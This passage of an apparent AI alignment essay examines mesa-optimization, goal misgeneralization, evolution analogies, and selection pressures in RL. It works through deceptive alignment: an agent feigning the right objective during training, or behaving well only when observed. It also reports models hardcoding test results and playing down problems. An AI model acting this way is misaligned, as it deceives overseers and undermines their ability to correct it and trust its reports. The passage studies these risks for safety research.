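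Both sides accept that the lander contains a search once it has a route finder, and much of this dispute is about what to call the lander then. They differ more substantially over whether dangerous ability requires search. Hubinger thought it did, but was "pretty uncertain". Rohin Shah agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics, and noted that people with other intuitions did not find the post convincing.

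Barnett and Hubinger also disagreed about tools for looking inside networks. Barnett worried that a tool built to find a search process and identify its objective would miss the lander's fault. Hubinger expected a fixed switch statement to be easy to read. He was more concerned about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's own optimization, as people's objectives seem to.

With in-context adaptation, a network's actions can influence its later aims, because the actions affect its input, the input affects its activations, and the activations may determine what it aims at next. An engineer who had listed every case in the weights would still have to work out which cases the network could bring about through its own actions.

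Experiments support the middle of the argument, but they don't show that any network searches. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues separate two kinds of failure using CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the researchers change the contrast of the picture, the agent plays badly because its abilities don't carry over. If they move the coin, which in training was always at the far end of the level, the agent still runs and jumps well but often passes the coin and heads for the end. The sphere-visiting agent that followed its partner into penalties failed in a similar way, and it also adapts in context.

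The argument from generalization can also apply to the most serious risks. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Carlsmith proposes first making sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs. Engineers can't simply test the AI on dangerous inputs, so they have to rely on its good behaviour carrying over from the safe ones. They face this problem whether the AI searches, learns or only responds.

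### Three ways to compare a network with evolution

The comparison with human evolution seems to support the first four premises at once. Evolution produced brains that optimize, their objectives differ from genetic fitness, the difference became obvious in modern conditions, and people pursue their own ends very competently. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an existence proof "to some extent", but they base their argument on other grounds.

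One version of the evolution analogy treats evolution as training and the brain as the trained network. Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the two processes select different things. Genes mostly determine how a newborn will learn and what its brain will treat as rewarding, while a network's weights specify its behaviour much more directly. People in a modern city behave differently from their ancestors on the savannah, but they learned that behaviour while growing up in the city, so this is not a case of a trained system being deployed in a new environment.

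Pope described a set-up that would match human evolution more closely.

1. Engineers choose a reward function, F.
2. They train a population of new networks to earn high rewards from F.
3. They score the trained networks by a different criterion, C.
4. They adjust F so that the next population will score better on C, and repeat the process.

For evolution, C is genetic fitness, and F consists of rewards such as the pleasures of food and sex. Animals learn from F rather than directly from fitness because their descendants appear too rarely, and too long after the actions that led to them, to teach them anything. A new population that grows up in an unfamiliar environment under the old F will learn to get what F rewards, whether or not that still increases fitness. Ordinary training has no second layer of this kind, so Pope thought the human case revealed little about ordinary training.

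Evolution and network training also differ in timing. Pope estimated that a human brain takes billions of learning steps for each step of evolution. One step per second for 30 years would be about a billion. In the two-machine experiment by Wang and colleagues, an episode lasted only 100 pulls. Engineers can also choose how often to check and correct a network, whereas evolution has no way to detect and correct a person's drift from its objective.

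Someone replied to Pope that a second layer of training isn't necessary. If many rules fit the training data and most of them fail elsewhere, selection will probably find one that fails, unless it is biased towards good ones. The lander and the CoinRun agent suggest that this is right, since each has only one layer of training. But the reply also makes evolution less important as evidence, because the outcome depends on which rules gradient descent tends to find, and we have to study gradient descent to learn that.

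Steven Byrnes had made a similar criticism of the comparison in 2021. He compared the genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. In this analogy, evolution searches for a learning algorithm, which engineers mostly design themselves. If Byrnes is right, a trained network resembles an adult, and in-context adaptation resembles an adult following a conversation or keeping track of a card game.

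No single biological process matches all in-context adaptation. A network's response to the three worked sums is closest to cue-driven plasticity, because the sums indicate which already trained operation to use. The bandit networks are closer to lifetime learning, because the results of their actions change what they do next. But when an episode ends, they lose what they learned during it and start the next one with only what training gave them, whereas a rat keeps what it has learned.

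The human case bears on the argument about inner alignment because inherited rewards shaped people's aims over decades. The same could happen in a network with fixed weights only if training gave it an evaluation signal that differed from the base objective, and if a single run lasted long enough for that signal to shape new aims. The bandit networks meet neither condition. An agent that works for weeks and reads its own notes might meet the second, so the human case is a better reason to worry about such an agent than about a model that answers one prompt.

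Biology also suggests how adaptation could leave a bad objective in place. Dingemanse (2026), in *Multivariate social strategies buffer the fitness consequences of phenotype–environment mismatches*, studied house sparrows that differ consistently in how much they search for food and how much they exploit what other birds find. Which tactic works better depends on what the rest of the group does. When Dingemanse changed the make-up of groups, sparrows adjusted their own tactics and caused their partners to adjust theirs. These responses reduced the differences in fitness between individuals by 47%, leaving natural selection less to act on.

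The same could happen in training. Suppose two networks have different inner objectives and would score 0.9 and 0.5 if neither adapted to its instructions. When both adapt, they score 0.9 and 0.8. The gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, so training selects much less strongly for the better objective. This doesn't require intent or awareness of training in either network.

### What varied training selects for

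A trait can also spread in training because it happens to accompany high reward, even if nobody rewards the trait itself. Biologists describe this with the Price equation. If answers become more common in proportion to their reward, and each answer either has a trait or lacks it, the change in the trait's frequency is

$$\Delta T=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,s)}{\bar r}$$

Here r is an answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and s is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if not. Suppose the trait is mentioning the grader, and the two answers in ten that have it earn 1 each while the other eight earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.6 and the covariance of r and s is 0.08, so the trait's frequency rises by 0.08/0.6, or about 13 percentage points, from 20% to 33%. The theorem about variance that Frank borrowed from genetics is the special case in which the trait is fitness.

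*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests how well this kind of calculation tracks reinforcement learning. In one experiment, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The researchers made a trait correlate with that quality but did not reward the trait itself. The equation's results closely matched the trait's level over repeated updates. The trait could not spread if no action displayed it at the start, however useful it might have been.

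In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and test it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as figuring out what earns reward and doing that.

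*Physics of RL*, an earlier post about a toy model, explains why. In the model, each attempt at a task relies either on a skill specific to that task or on reasoning about what the grader wants. If 10,000 attempts are split evenly among 10 environments, each specific skill is practised at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the maximum falls to 10. If reasoning about the grader transfers perfectly between environments, it can benefit from every attempt that uses it, however many environments there are. The 2019 toy model of Hubinger and colleagues has the same structure, because its ready-made heuristics also share a fixed budget.

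In simulations of the model, enough variety in the environments could make up for a low initial rate of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in that initial rate multiplied the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

This result depends on reward-seeking giving better results on average from the start and transferring at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't improve attempts that reason about the grader, an assumption the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't reward-seeking. Another noted that if reasoning about the grader only works on top of a specific skill, it may be more effective for training to keep improving that skill. Variety is therefore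 a reason to expect general strategies, but reward-seeking is only one of them.

Which strategy wins may also depend on chance. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process in which the strategies a model happens to try first can determine what it learns. This agrees with the Price equation, because a strategy that never appears can't earn a reward. The same process might also explain why results differ between models. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

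Biologists also expect variety to favour general mechanisms, but only under certain conditions, such as when the past is a good enough guide to the present (Frankenhuis and colleagues; Wright and colleagues). The toy model similarly assumes that what a model learns in one environment helps it in another.

Animals and language models differ most in what their general mechanism aims at. Many animals evolved the ability to learn because their environments varied, but they learn from food, pain and warmth, and apart from some humans, none seems to reason about its genetic fitness. A language model may not see its reward before it answers, but it has read about tests, graders and training, and can often infer what a grader will check. It may therefore be able to aim at the base objective itself, which a rat cannot. The prediction about reward-seeking depends on this difference, so the biological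 evidence supports the claim about generality much better than the claim about reward.

A reward-seeker complicates the inner alignment argument. If it pursues exactly what training rewards, its inner objective matches the base objective, and it is inner aligned in the 2019 sense. It may still behave badly when the grader makes mistakes, or when there is no grader and it has to guess what one would have rewarded.

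### What concealment needs

Hubinger and colleagues call it deceptive alignment when a capable inner optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. The earlier agent's objective is to collect red objects, although training rewards it for reaching doors. If it goes for a red object during training, it gets that one object, but training then changes its objective so that it never collects another. It could instead go to the door, which gets it nothing now but may let it collect 100 red objects after training ends. Going to the door serves its current objective better as long as it has more than a 1% chance of keeping that objective until then.

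This calculation requires much more than adaptation. The agent has to care about red objects in later mazes, because one that cares only about the present maze has no reason to wait. It needs a model of training that includes what training rewards and the fact that training could change it. It must also expect the pressure to end, or be able to tell when nobody is checking.

A prompt can supply some of what deception requires, since a language model could read in its context that it is in training and what its grader prefers. A lasting objective is harder to get from a prompt, because the activations disappear when the run ends. The bandit networks start every episode from the same hidden state, so no aim formed during one episode could make them sacrifice reward for the sake of the next. An objective that persists across contexts must be in the weights or in something the model can read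 again, such as notes it has left for itself. In-context adaptation could therefore help a model deceive, but it would rarely be the source of the objective that the deception protects.

*Physics of RL* assumes that a deceptive AI has to think about reward, and its readers debated this. One imagined an AI that was meant to promote dumbbells but learned to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It might act aligned simply because doing so leads to more of what it wants. Another replied that such an AI might go unnoticed but would not resist detection, and that it would have to reason about the training process to protect its goal from training. The second reader granted that if an AI feared only being judged unsafe and kept out of use, it could pretend to be aligned during evaluations without thinking about reward.

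A model can also behave well for the wrong reason without deceptive alignment. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which is earning reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. If a model sees that it could cheat on a programming test but writes honest code because it concludes that a grader would probably catch it, it is seeking reward without hacking it. A well-known agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward without any concept of reward.

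The model that writes honest code out of caution need not have any plans beyond the task. Redwood Research describes the classic reward-seeker as pursuing high reward in the current episode, so it lacks the lasting objective that deceptive alignment needs. The evidence in Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also suggests that present models lack such an objective. They routinely do things like writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems, but this behaviour is still "somewhat incoherent", unlike the behaviour that a steady aim across contexts would produce.

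These requirements are the same under all four views, but how easily a network could meet them depends on the view. A network that searches could compare one red object with 100. A fixed rule could produce the same good behaviour in training, but the network would keep behaving well afterwards unless it also had a rule for recognizing the end of training.

### What developers should look for

A developer who accepts the internal-search view should look for circuits that hold several plans and choose between them, like those researchers eventually found in the Sokoban network. The developer should then identify what determines the choice by altering the suspected part and checking whether the network selects a different plan. This could reveal a wrong objective before it does any damage. But the developer would find no such circuits in the simple red-seeking lander, and in the lander with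 a route finder would find only the route finder, which is the one part that works properly.

On the learning-rule view, the developer would look for an evaluation signal, meaning activations that rise after good results and fall after bad ones, then alter it and check whether later choices change. The test is most useful when the signal and the real reward disagree. If a model's signal rises when a report merely looks finished, and the model then produces more such reports, the developer has found an objective that differs from the intended one. The lander would pass this inspection too, because it learns nothing while it flies.

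A developer who holds the disturbance view would change the conditions and watch what happens. Painting one landing pad blue would expose the lander's reliance on colour at once, and the developer wouldn't need to know how the lander works inside. A developer who holds the mere-response view would run the same tests, but to find out how a policy generalizes, and would also vary the colour of the pads in training. Varied training makes colour a less reliable guide, but it may also make a language model more likely to reason about its grader, if van der Weij and colleagues are right.

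Changing the conditions works less well against a model that recognizes the change as a test, because such a model might land on the blue pad whenever somebody is watching. To catch it, a developer would have to search the model's internals for its objective, or change what it believes about who is watching and what they reward. The simple lander has no beliefs to change, so a developer worried about both kinds of failure can't rely on either method alone.
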